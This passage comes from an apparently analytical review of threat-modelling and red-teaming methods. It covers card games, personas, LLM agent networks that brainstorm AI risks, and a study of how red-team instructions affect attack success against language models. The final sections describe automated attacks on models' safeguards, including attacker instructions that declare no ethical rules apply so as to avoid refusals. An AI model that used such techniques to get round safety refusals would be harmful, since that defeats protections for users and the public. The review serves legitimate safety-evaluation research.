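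*The Creator Destroyer Method* (Thung, Leeuwenkamp and de Valk, 2024) describes one of the newer methods, a two-hour exercise from the Netherlands in which security officers invent a mythical creature and then play it, using cardboard masks. The exercise addresses two problems. Manuals advise red teams to bring in outsiders for a fresh view, but some security arrangements are too sensitive to show them. An organisation's own officers already know the arrangements, but they are used to thinking rationally and may overlook threats driven by motives such as envy or vanity.

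The officers know beforehand only that they will be looking for unknown threats. They have ten minutes to build a cardboard model of the world in which their security plan will operate. Each officer then draws a mythical creature that lives there, writes down its harmful powers, makes a mask and costume, and acts the creature out. Still in costume, the team conspires to breach its own plan. The officers also draw cards that name the seven deadly sins and consider how each sin could undermine the plan. Afterwards they fill in a reflection form, discuss the session and try to turn the creatures' powers into realistic threats.

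Thung and colleagues tried the exercise with 68 people in 18 teams. Only 18 of them worked in security: 12 security coordinators from the Dutch government and six professionals on a course about radicalisation and terrorism. The others were 45 students of design or applied AI and five designers from a company. The researchers interviewed the early groups and later added the reflection form. Most participants enjoyed the exercise and felt it had given them new perspectives, but many doubted that such an unrealistic exercise could be very effective.

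The trial had no comparison group, and the article gives no count of the threats that the teams found. The trial therefore provides evidence about how the exercise felt to participants, but not about whether an ordinary two-hour discussion would have worked as well. Thung and colleagues conclude that the method lets people identify more threats, but their evidence can't support that conclusion.

The sessions also raise doubts about the costumes. During the conspiracy, the part most like red teaming, many participants struggled to stay in character and produced fewer original ideas. The clearest useful result came from the "vanity" card. Security coordinators realised that if someone like the prime minister visited, their head of security might ignore protocol and go to greet the guest in person, leaving nobody in charge if something went wrong. This was a real weakness they had overlooked,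 but they found it by thinking about a colleague's pride, and the card might have prompted the same thought without any masks.

### The case for creativity training

In *Creativity training needs assessment for homeland security enterprise*, d'Amato and Hunter (2023) looked at whether security staff in the United States need creativity in their jobs. They searched two databases of job descriptions, O*NET and the Careers in the Military Database, for tasks, knowledge, skills and abilities that match the creative process. They recommend training in creative problem-solving and setting aside time for creative thinking, for example through red teaming. Both later worked on NCITE's experiments with AI.

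A needs assessment of this kind can show that a job calls for creativity, but not that a course would make anyone more creative. An analyst who anticipates new kinds of attack would presumably benefit from more original ideas, but a training course might not lead to any. D'Amato and Hunter accept that the benefits of training would depend on the organisation, its leaders and how confident staff are in their own creativity.

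### A checklist, a deck of cards and an invented attacker

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), including Forrest Shull and Nancy Mead, came much closer to testing whether creative methods find more threats. They studied threat modelling, which the US Department of Defense requires for the systems it buys. In threat modelling, people use a description of a system to list ways someone might attack it. The researchers chose three methods that approach this task differently.

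Microsoft developed the STRIDE checklist. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, then checks its parts for six types of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have).

The Security Cards are a deck of 42 cards from the University of Washington, published as *Security and Privacy Threat Discovery Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013). They cover how an attack affects people, as well as attackers' motivations, resources and methods. Each card in this prepared list gives a general topic, such as money or inside knowledge, as a starting point for discussion, and the team still has to work out the threat to its own system.

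In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, a team invents an attacker with particular motives, goals and skills, then works out what that person would do. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) gives the example of "Mike", a contractor who installs equipment for a town's sewage system. The town turns him down for a job, and he takes revenge by making the equipment release sewage. Mike is based on a man convicted over a sewage spill in Queensland in 2000. Mike's grudge would fit easily into the MCT, but the MCT leaves out the kind of technical knowledge he has.

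The participants ranged from beginners to professionals in software engineering and cybersecurity. DePaul, Washington and the University of Utah taught them the methods. Each team applied one method to one of two small systems, a drone or a computer application for aircraft maintenance, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the threats that teams reported with those that experts had identified. The table combines Mead's team counts with the findings in *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), a blog post that Mead co-wrote for the institute.

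| | STRIDE | Security Cards | Persona non Grata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Types of threat found | Depended on the team's background | Almost all, when the teams' results are combined | Only some |
| False positives | Few | Many | Few |
| Consistency between teams | Low | Low | High |

None of the three methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The Security Cards did best only when the researchers combined the results of many teams, since each team found a limited set of threats and these sets differed considerably. Suppose the experts list ten threats and every team finds four. Five teams with cards might find all ten if their sets differ enough, while five persona teams might all find the same four. But an organisation with only one team would get four threats from either method.

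The combined result is harder to interpret because 23 teams used the Security Cards and only 13 used STRIDE. If every team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular threat, regardless of method, the chance that at least one team noticed it would be 69 per cent with 23 teams but only 49 per cent with 13. The published summaries don't mention any correction for this, so the difference in team numbers may explain some of the Security Cards' lead over STRIDE.

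STRIDE may also have been at a disadvantage because, as Mead explains, it is meant for a later stage of development, when engineers can draw the data flows. Two of the partner universities had each developed one of the creative methods, and teachers may have been more enthusiastic about their own. The researchers called their work "just one study" and wanted it replicated before making strong claims about any method.

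Other research supports at least the finding that STRIDE produces few false positives. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, tested STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Threat Modeling* (2018), a survey of 12 methods, the students reported fairly few incorrect threats but missed fairly many real ones. The study didn't include a creative method, so it can't show whether cards or personas would have helped the students find the threats they missed.

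### When an unusual idea counts as an error

The Security Cards' high rate of false positives could be a serious weakness or what a red team wants. The researchers judged the teams' answers against the experts' list, and Mead says that threats outside it "may be false positives or just unusual". If a team noticed a real threat that all the experts had overlooked, it could have counted against the method.

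*Cyber Threat Modeling* attributes the false positives to the way the cards encourage people to brainstorm unusual scenarios. That would explain an increase in original and realistic threats as well as in nonsense. Telling them apart would require checking whether an attacker could carry out each extra threat, and the summaries don't report such a check. They therefore support the claim that cards can lead people beyond an existing list, but not that the extra ideas are feasible.

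False positives matter more when they take longer to investigate. Thung and colleagues contrast American techniques, which are mainly meant to avoid wrong assessments, with an Israeli approach to red teaming that is mainly meant to avoid missing a threat. A planner using the Israeli approach might accept twenty bad ideas from a session with the cards to find one threat that nobody had considered. But if each idea takes a week to investigate, the twenty bad ones would take one person nearly five months.

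### Why the researchers combined the methods

Mead, Shull and colleagues (2018) wanted to combine the wide coverage of the Security Cards with the consistency of Persona non Grata. *A Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* sets out their procedure, which uses the cards to produce many ideas and personas to weed out the poor ones. They couldn't simply run one method after the other, because each was already a complete way of modelling threats.

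In the combined method, engineers, security experts and the system's users or buyers brainstorm with the cards. They describe who might attack the system and why, keeping even ideas that seem unlikely or illogical. They then drop the attackers who seem unlikely or have no realistic way in. For each remaining attacker, they record the target, the action, the likely result and its severity. They can then go on to a formal risk assessment. The order of these steps follows the stage model of creativity.

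The second step could remove the threats that the cards helped people find. In the original study, teams that worked with personas tended to report only some types of threat, so a persona may be a poor filter for the rest. In *Security Engineering*, a report on a larger project that included the SEI's work, Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017) recognised this problem and proposed counting the ideas a team drops and checking whether any match real threats. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the filter mostly removes bad ideas or good ones.

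The hybrid method has had only limited trials. The 2017 report applies it to drones that deliver emergency supplies after a flood. The example rates everything in the parts on attackers' resources and methods as high impact, which wouldn't help a team decide what to investigate first. The researchers later used the method on a medium-sized real project, but adapted it to what the project's managers wanted. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that this case study led to no general conclusions.

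The researchers also tried to make use of the differences between teams. In *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling*, Mead, Shull, Spears and colleagues (2017) used machine learning and visualisation to merge many students' imagined attackers into a single set. The students, 108 in all, worked on the same drone system in teams of three or four. Merging removes the duplicates between people that MCT scoring leaves in. But the researchers tried the method on only one system, and a merged set can't include a threat that every student missed.

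### Standard advice that nobody has tested

The SEI study stands out partly because so little of the standard advice on red teaming has been tested. Reviewers at the University at Albany looked for the evidence behind common recommendations, and they describe seven of the 11 they discuss as lacking empirical tests or validation. The seven include making the red team independent, giving it a clear mandate and choosing members with varied knowledge and backgrounds.

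Wide agreement can make this advice look better supported than it is. The reviewers list ten publications that warn against "mirror imaging", the mistake of assuming that an adversary thinks like the red team, but found no direct test of whether avoiding it helps. They also found that most publications recommending support from an organisation's leaders cite the same 2003 Defense Science Board report, so many of them may be repeating one opinion.

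Untested advice can still be good, and a team hardly needs an experiment to see that it should know its task. The value of diversity is harder to judge without evidence because diversity can have drawbacks, especially if it means showing outsiders a secret plan. Thung and colleagues designed their exercise to provide a fresh view without outsiders. But nobody seems to have measured how much outsiders add, so it's hard to say what an organisation loses by leaving them out.

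Experts also disagree about whether planners should try to think like an attacker. The Albany reviewers list it as a recommended practice. Adam Shostack, a threat modelling specialist, argues in Dark Reading's *Let's Play Raising the Stakes for Threat Modeling With Card Games* that people go wrong when they try this and should concentrate on technique. The SEI results give some support to both views, since teams that began with an imagined attacker agreed with one another more but overlooked some types of threat. *Cyber Threat Modeling* also mentions critics who worry that a team expecting a sophisticated attack by a foreign government may overlook a much simpler route that the same government would try first.

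Participants' opinions are easier to collect than counts of valid threats, and some newer research focuses on opinions. *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025) compared three kinds of threat diagram with 38 bachelor's students, mainly to learn whether people with little technical background found them acceptable. Acceptability matters because people may abandon a method they dislike, but the Dutch exercise shows that people can enjoy a method and still have good reason to doubt that it works.

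### When the system is a general-purpose AI model

In 2021, Mead still listed trying these methods on machine-learning systems as an idea for future research. A student project that Mead describes instead examined whether deliberately altered inputs could make an image-recognition model fail. Any claim about how the SEI results would carry over to a general-purpose AI model is therefore an inference.

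STRIDE would probably miss a lot of misuse, because its six categories describe breaches of a system's own security. Someone who logs in with a genuine account and has a chatbot write a fraudulent letter may not commit any of these breaches. The chatbot has worked as designed, and the victim may never have used it. The Security Cards might do better because they also prompt people to think about motives and effects on human beings, though that advantage is still untested.

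Scoring the results would also be much harder. A drone has a limited number of parts and jobs, so experts can hope to list most of the serious threats to it. A general-purpose model can help with almost anything people do with words or code, so no group of experts could list every way to misuse it. Their list would in effect be another hazard taxonomy, and counting every idea outside it as a false positive would penalise teams for finding misuses the experts had missed.

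Agreement between teams would also be less reassuring for a chatbot than for a drone. When several teams independently find the same weakness in a drone, an engineer has some reason to trust the method, but teams that suggest the same misuse of a chatbot may just have read the same news stories. A red team looking for unfamiliar misuse might prefer teams whose answers differ, as long as it has the resources to check them, even though consistency was the main strength of Persona non Grata.

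Another difficulty with personas is that a team has to decide what skills the attacker has. Mike already knew how to control the sewage equipment, but someone who misuses an AI model may get the necessary skills from the model itself. A drone's abilities change mainly when engineers redesign it, but developers now release new AI models every few months, so an idea that a team sensibly rejected in spring may be feasible by autumn.

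## Experiments on brainstorming AI risks

The SEI's participants looked for threats to a drone and a maintenance application. Other researchers have asked people and language models to think of harms from AI systems. The most elaborate of these experiments, by Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia at Nokia Bell Labs, appears in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (September 2026). A language model plays many different people, who pass ideas about risks to one another. The researchers tried this method on a companion chatbot, which offers its users conversation and emotional support.

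The best version of the method scored higher for novelty than simpler ways of using a language model. Human teams also listed more risks when they started from its ideas than from those of AI practitioners. Both results give some reason to hope that a procedure can help people think beyond the obvious harms. They are much weaker evidence about misuse, because most of the harms were accidents or unintended side effects.

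### Simulated stakeholders in a network

The method starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. The language model plays each role and names other kinds of people who influence the chatbot or are affected by it. It then does the same for each new role. A program merges roles that are nearly the same, and the process stops when no new ones appear or after a set number of rounds. This process, which the researchers call "snowballing", added parents, clinical pharmacists and mental health researchers, among others.

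In the second stage, the simulated stakeholders exchange ideas. The program links two roles if one of them named the other, then removes the weakest links. Each stakeholder suggests risks, reads the risks that its immediate neighbours pass on, and suggests more. Links run in only one direction and never form a loop, so if a developer's ideas reach a regulator, the regulator's reply can't reach the developer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that influence between real people is more mutual.

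The researchers compared three layouts. In a hierarchy, ideas flow from senior roles to junior ones. In a random network, chance determines the links. A small-world network consists of tight clusters with a few long links between them, so a short chain connects almost any two members. The researchers hoped that similar stakeholders would develop an idea together in their cluster before the long links carried it to people with a different point of view.

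The third stage ranks each risk by the network position of the stakeholders who raised it. One ranking favours stakeholders with many links, and another favours those who are close to everyone else. The ranking that produced the most novel risks used betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others. Suppose three engineers all know one another, as do three doctors, and a compliance officer knows one person in each group. The officer has only two links but lies on the route between every engineer and every doctor, which is nine pairs. An engineer who knows only the other two engineers also has two links but isn't on the shortest route between any two people.

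The reasoning is that someone between two groups may notice risks that neither group sees alone. But a risk's score is summed over all the stakeholders who raised it, so a commonly raised risk can still outrank an unusual one raised by a single well-placed stakeholder.

### Where the extra novelty came from

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners, including company staff, researchers and students, had listed in eight 105-minute workshops. Five AI ethicists recruited through Prolific rated risks for novelty, from mundane to imaginative, and for plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and specificity to companion chatbots. Zhou and colleagues averaged the five ratings other than novelty into a combined score and converted all scores to a five-point scale.

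| Method | Novelty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Several agents without a designed network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles, ranked by betweenness | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Small-world network, about 30 fixed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Random network, snowballed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small-world network, snowballed roles, ranked by number of links | 3.18 | 4.05 |
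| Small-world network, snowballed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.48 | 3.99 |

The best version scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than the single model and 0.5 points higher than the other agents. The raters originally scored novelty from 1 to 3, so if the researchers stretched the scale evenly, these gains equal about 0.55 and 0.25 points on the raters' scale.

The small-world layout contributed much less to this improvement than the title suggests. With only five fixed roles, the small-world network scored barely higher than a single model and well below the agents without a designed network. Snowballing from those five roles added 1.12 points, while switching from random links to a small-world layout added 0.26 and ranking by betweenness instead of the number of links added 0.30. Simulating more kinds of people seems to matter most, and a team could do that without network theory.

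Research on a different task also gives little reason to expect much benefit from the layout. Wang et al. (2025) had eight agents debate questions with known answers, using random, sparse, small-world and fully connected networks. Accuracy differed by at most about two percentage points, and the small-world network was never the most accurate. This doesn't rule out a benefit for brainstorming, because finding a correct answer is different from finding an unusual risk.

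Zhou and colleagues report these averages without significance tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also tried 28 versions of the network, so the highest score is probably partly luck. The single model had only one attempt, while the network had many agents working over several rounds. A single model with the same amount of computing might have done better, although models' tendency to repeat their ideas would have limited the gain.

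The single prompt is also a weak substitute for earlier brainstorming tools. Zhou and colleagues treat it as representative of three of them (AHA!, ExploreGen and Farsight) but did not run the tools themselves. AHA! already generates a list of stakeholders and prompts a model separately about each one. The 1.1-point gain is therefore over a plain request to a model, and nobody knows how AHA! would compare with the network.

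### What counted as novel

A more serious limitation is that the novelty scores cannot show that the best network found risks the practitioners had missed. To compare the methods, the researchers looked for practitioners' risks that matched something a system had produced. They found matches for 108 of the 244 (44 per cent) and used only these in the evaluation, so a risk the practitioners had missed could not count. The scores do show that the best network tended to reproduce the practitioners' more unusual ideas.

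This excludes the ideas that would interest a red team most. It also means that no system's output matched 136 of the practitioners' risks, more than half of the total.

The raters also scored novelty fairly generously. They gave 5 out of 5 to a simulated parent's concern that users would rely too much on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, though Zhou and colleagues admit that earlier researchers had already documented this harm. The practitioners had listed social alienation from overreliance too. A simulated product manager's worry that the chatbot might not work with existing infrastructure scored 1. The scale seems useful for separating human consequences from routine engineering problems, but a high score doesn't mean that a risk is missing from published lists.

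Researchers can also check whether ideas are new by comparing them with existing documents. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life and sort them into the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. Compliance experts judged 94.5 per cent of the risk levels correct. The researchers then compared the uses with about three million scientific papers, which did not cover roughly 12 per cent of them.

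This measure is less subjective than asking five people whether an idea seems imaginative, but it can also mislead. The "overlooked" uses include checking travellers against watchlists at borders, which officials already do every day. Scientists may have little reason to write about such a routine practice. The researchers also matched uses to papers by automatically comparing the meaning of short texts, with a strict threshold, so they could easily have missed a paper that described the same use in different words.

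### Eleven teams with two different lists

In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the network's ideas would help people brainstorm. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Half used chatbots several times a day. The researchers divided them into 11 teams of three or four, then randomly assigned six teams to read 20 risks from the network and five to read 20 risks from the practitioners.

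All the teams then used the Futures Wheel, a method for working out chains of consequences. Participants put the chatbot in the centre of a diagram and ask what would happen if people used it. They write the answers in a ring around it, write what would follow from each answer in a second ring, and repeat the process for a third. The researchers counted the risks in each ring and sorted them using the MIT AI Risk taxonomy.

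| Average number of risks per team | Network's list | Practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third ring | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Human–computer interaction | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| AI system safety failures and limitations | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy and security | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Teams with the network's list found about a third more risks, and the whole difference came from the second and third rings. Zhou and colleagues call this a significant improvement but report no significance test. With so few teams, whether the gap is significant depends heavily on how much teams within each group differed from one another. By a rough calculation, a gap of 5.5 risks would not be statistically significant if the standard deviation within each group were above four. The standard deviation can't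 be worked out from the published averages.

The abstract and the introduction also list different categories as having improved. Both include systemic and human–computer interaction risks, but the abstract adds environmental risks and the introduction adds socioeconomic ones. The taxonomy combines environmental and socioeconomic risks in one category, so the results can't support a claim about either on its own. The published results have no "systemic" category, and the term seems to refer to later consequences in general. Neither section mentions the large difference in AI system safety failures.

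The category averages are also hard to reconcile with the totals. The four categories in the table account for 18.3 of the network group's 21.1 risks per team, but only 9.9 of the practitioner group's 15.6. That would leave the practitioner group with more risks in the remaining categories, 5.7 against 2.8, yet Zhou and colleagues say this group was ahead only in privacy and security. Perhaps many of its risks fitted no category, or the researchers calculated some averages differently. The totals are easier to trust than the breakdown until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

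Even the totals are ambiguous, because both groups started from a list. The researchers wanted to solve the problem of facing a blank page, but the experiment had no teams without a list. The network's list may have helped people think further ahead, or the practitioners' list may have held them back. If teams without a list would have found 21 risks, the network's list did not raise the total.

The lists also differed in how concrete their entries were, which has little to do with networks. Many entries in the network's list describe a specific event, such as a user taking medicine incorrectly after misunderstanding the chatbot. The practitioners' list has vaguer entries, such as "Difficulties in legislating effectively". It is easier to say what might follow from a medication mistake than from a difficulty in legislating. Nobody has tested whether rewriting the practitioners' risks in the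 same concrete style would alone close the gap.

The researchers measured only the number and categories of the teams' risks, not their quality. A Futures Wheel encourages people to keep extending a chain of events, and each extra step gives them another chance to write something unlikely.

### When a team wants help from AI

The 244 practitioner risks came from a related study, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, April 2026), in which AI's effect on novelty was much less impressive. The study included ten workshops with 54 people, six about a companion chatbot and four about a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. In half of the workshops for each system, the team could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

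For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48 per cent more ideas, but that figure includes benefits and ways to reduce risks. For risks alone, the increase was 20 per cent, from 80 to 96. Five raters also found these risks more plausible, likely and severe, and easier to engage with. Novelty hardly changed, averaging 1.83 out of 3 with the assistant and 1.80 without it. For the kidney system, the teams with AI listed 46 risks and the others 42. The risks from the teams with AI were more specific to that system, but again not significantly more novel.

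These results should also be read with some caution, because only three chatbot teams had the assistant and three didn't, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference. But the raters agreed fairly well (0.71 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the results didn't suggest a large gain in novelty that a bigger experiment might confirm.

The September results don't contradict this, because they compare AI methods with one another. If we convert the April novelty ratings to a five-point scale, people working without AI averaged about 2.6 for chatbot risks, between the September scores of 2.32 for the single model and 3.48 for the best network. These figures don't show that the network is more imaginative than people, because its score comes from highly ranked ideas that matched selected practitioner risks, while the April average includes everything the teams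 wrote down.

It is also unclear how well the practitioners' 244 risks represent what people can do without AI. Zhou and colleagues say the risks came from eight workshops that started from a blank slate, but Govers and colleagues list only five chatbot workshops, with 26 participants, in which no AI tool was available. Some of the risks may therefore have come from teams that had AI help.

The April study is more informative about when people want such help. In an earlier round of workshops, the assistant posted its own ideas every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it patronising. In the final version, the assistant offered ideas only when asked. Teams mostly turned to it when they were out of ideas or short of time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. One participant noticed that people became less critical of its suggestions when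 they were in a hurry.

Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints at the start, while people are still thinking for themselves, and help more later, when the team needs to group ideas or work out solutions. They noticed that the risks people thought of themselves tended to concern society and the long term, whereas the assistant's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could do. If that pattern holds generally, a team that consults a model first may lose some of its most distinctive ideas. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the researchers didn't assign some teams to use the assistant early and others late.

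### Earlier tools and a comparison with a taxonomy

The earlier tools show that language models can help even without a network. *RiskLens* (2026) describes AHA! and ExploreGen as ways to make possible uses and consequences concrete enough for designers to examine. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a grid of stakeholders against problems with an AI system. For each cell, the tool writes the start of a short story, such as one in which a hiring system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. A person or a language model then finishes it by describing the harm.

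The researchers tried this on five systems, including ones for hiring and diagnosing disease, and collected 4,113 answers from 98 online workers and GPT-3. Only 7 per cent were nonsense or not really harms. The workers and the model identified a similar number of types of harm, but not all the same ones, so combining their answers covered more. For hiring, the workers averaged 11.1 types per stakeholder, GPT-3 10.9, and the two together 13.6. But the combined set contained about twice as many answers, and a second batch from either source alone would probably have added some types too.

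All nine experts the researchers interviewed found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. Some also worried about having to read through so many. Generating ideas had become easy, and the work had shifted to deciding which ones deserved attention.

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled comparison with a checklist. It tested the Farsight tool on 42 Google employees who had experience writing instructions for AI applications. The tool appears beside the window where the user writes instructions for a new application. It shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, stakeholders and harms, which the user can edit.

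Each participant first had ten minutes to list possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then used one of three tools to think about a system that detects toxic text. Some had Farsight, some had a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and the rest had a guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a taxonomy of 20 types of harm. Finally, they had ten minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help. Comparing the first and last tasks shows whether people had learned something they could use on their own.

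People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on average than before, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed almost the same number as before, with an average change of −0.14. This is good evidence that working through examples can help people more than reading a taxonomy, at least for a few minutes afterwards. The three groups had 14 people each and the same time limits, so the comparison is fairer than most in this field.

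It measures the number of harms, though, not their originality. The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change significantly, but the raters agreed so little that these averages aren't very informative. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three participants listed fewer harms after using the guide, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it demanded too much effort. A shorter checklist might have done better.

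People may also find more harms because a tool gets them to spend longer looking. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 29 practitioners either ordinary stories about AI harms or surprising, vivid ones. In one vivid story, a maintenance system neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. People who read the vivid stories identified five times as many new categories of harm but spent ten times as long on the task. That is a success if the aim is to interest people who usually ignore the subject. But they found fewer new categories per minute, so the result doesn't show that surprising examples make people more inventive.

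### Harms without an attacker

In these experiments, no one asked people or models to think like an adversary. Zhou and colleagues' simulated stakeholders include parents, managers and officials, who mostly worry about what could go wrong. In principle, snowballing could bring in a fraudster, since it involves asking who has influence over the system. But none of the 20 risks from the network that the researchers gave to the teams mentions an attacker. Two of the practitioners' 20 do, one about scams and one about malicious hackers. With lists this short, the difference may be due to chance, but a red team that switched from the practitioners' list to the network's would have lost both risks.

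Other tools deliberately steer people away from describing misuse. Buçinca and colleagues state that AHA! covers problems with an AI system's behaviour, not malicious use. In early tests, when an unfinished story didn't explain how people would use the system, both the workers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses instead of harmful consequences. The researchers reworded the stories to prevent this. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed some answers that might have been the most relevant to misuse.

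Govers and colleagues told participants to think as developers at the company that made the system, and to focus on risks a development team could realistically address. Someone following these instructions has a reason to leave out a fraud the developers couldn't prevent. Malicious use did come up, because it was one of six categories the AI assistant could suggest. The assistant's ideas for the chatbot included fraud and radicalisation, both familiar dangers.

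Farsight gives misuse more prominence by listing it alongside intended and high-stakes uses. After using either version, people were more likely to consider misuse on their own than after using the guide. Several participants said that imagining how people would use or misuse an application took creativity. When Farsight suggested that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to victims, some participants found the idea relevant and others thought it unrealistic. The raters scored how likely and severe each harm was, but nobody tested whether the tutor would help a scammer.

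## How red-team instructions change what is found

Buçinca and colleagues changed the wording of AHA!'s stories to steer people away from misuse, and the wording of a red team's instructions might steer testers just as easily. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues tested this by giving an AI agent different versions of real red-team instructions. Their study is the most direct evidence so far on whether testers do better with a vague or a specific target, but it measures how often attacks worked, not whether anyone found a new harm.

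### How instructions differ between exercises

Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some concerned the task, such as how narrow the area of risk was, how long the instructions were, and whether they included examples or defined harm. Others concerned working conditions. Human testers had from thirty minutes to two weeks, and were paid from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts.

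Most human red-teaming exercises already give testers some kind of list. In an appendix, Feffer and colleagues sort 26 of the human exercises by target. Testers in 21 of them received specific categories of harm, and testers in the other five could look for whatever they liked.

Instructions for people usually begin with a goal, while those for AI agents usually begin by assigning a role. Instructions for people also often include rules about what not to do, but many for AI agents say that no ethical rules apply, probably because the agent's safety training might otherwise make it refuse. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore have instructions with almost nothing in common. The review covers only published work, and some developers keep their instructions secret to prevent misuse.

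### Forty-five versions of five real instructions

Feffer and colleagues' experiment used instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions to target autonomy harm, physical harm or psychological harm, three categories from a published taxonomy. Autonomy harm covers restrictions on people's ability to make their own decisions or control their own work.

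Each version also had one of three levels of detail. The least detailed named only the broad kind of harm, the next named a narrower category within it, and the most detailed added a particular example. For autonomy harm, the narrower category was the loss of intellectual property, and the example was a case of copyright infringement. Five templates, three kinds of harm and three levels of detail made 45 sets of instructions.

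An AI agent wrote 100 attempts for each set, and an automatic method revised them to make them more effective. The researchers ran every attempt against five models, for 22,500 runs in total. Another AI model graded each response from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a success. Technical failures reduced the usable results to 20,812.

Anyone can download the five target models. The researchers asked several companies for permission to test closed models but received no reply. They repeated the experiment with one unnamed frontier model they had access to, both as a target and as the attacker.

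### Vague, specific and in between

Attempts succeeded more often with the vaguest and the most specific instructions than with the middle level. The differences were statistically significant but small. For every 100 attempts, about 18 succeeded with the vaguest instructions, 16 with the middle level and 17 with the most specific.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Vaguest | Middle level | Most specific |
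|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy harm | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The recovery at the most specific level comes entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success rates fell as the instructions became more specific. The effect also depended on the target model. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent with the vaguest instructions to 5.3 per cent with the most specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a serious danger triggered the model's refusals. Against Mistral-Small, a less heavily guarded model, the rate rose from 11.5 to 15.7 per cent. Red teams therefore can't draw a general rule from these results about how specific their instructions should be.

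The levels differ in subject as well as specificity. Intellectual property is only one part of autonomy harm, and a model's safeguards may be stronger or weaker there than for the other parts. Each kind of harm had only one narrower category, so the experiment can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the category chosen. The recovery might have disappeared with a different category of psychological harm. The p-values are very small because there were thousands of attempts, but the comparison rests on only nine descriptions of harm.

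Even the vaguest instructions named a kind of harm, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing between checklists and open-ended testing. Anthropic's original instructions let testers make the AI behave badly in almost any way, but the rewritten versions limited them to one category. The experiment therefore compares broad entries in a taxonomy with narrow ones, and no group could choose its own harms.

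### Examples and definitions

Examples made the largest difference in the study. Attempts succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples, and 14.4 per cent when they did not. Attempts succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm, at 15.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent without them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the agent something to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger refusals. If refusals are the reason, definitions might not hold back human testers, and might even help them recognise borderline cases.

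However, the researchers compared the five templates as they were, without adding or removing examples or definitions. Only Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's templates have examples, and only Meta's and the AI Security Institute's have definitions. The templates also differ in many other ways. For example, Meta's tells testers to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep each message to 30 words, and either instruction could make attacks less effective.

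Anthropic's template also encourages testers to be creative. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that telling people to be creative can improve their ideas, though the effect depends on the task and the other instructions. Some of the apparent benefit of examples might therefore come from this encouragement. Nobody has tested this by removing the sentence that encourages creativity and running the attempts again.

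The results with the frontier model as attacker also call for caution. In the original analysis, the effects of examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.182) were no longer significant. Both became highly significant once the researchers removed the part of the statistical model that allowed for other differences between templates. They removed it because five templates are too few to separate the effect of examples from the effect of the particular templates that contain them. That is true, but those other differences still exist when the analysis leaves them out. Both effects kept the same direction, which is encouraging, but a convincing test would need many more templates or versions that differ only in their examples.

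Instruction length had the strongest statistical association with success. Short instructions (18.0 per cent) and long ones (19.2 per cent) did better than medium ones (14.9 per cent). But against the frontier model, length made no significant difference.

### Instructions compared with the choice of model

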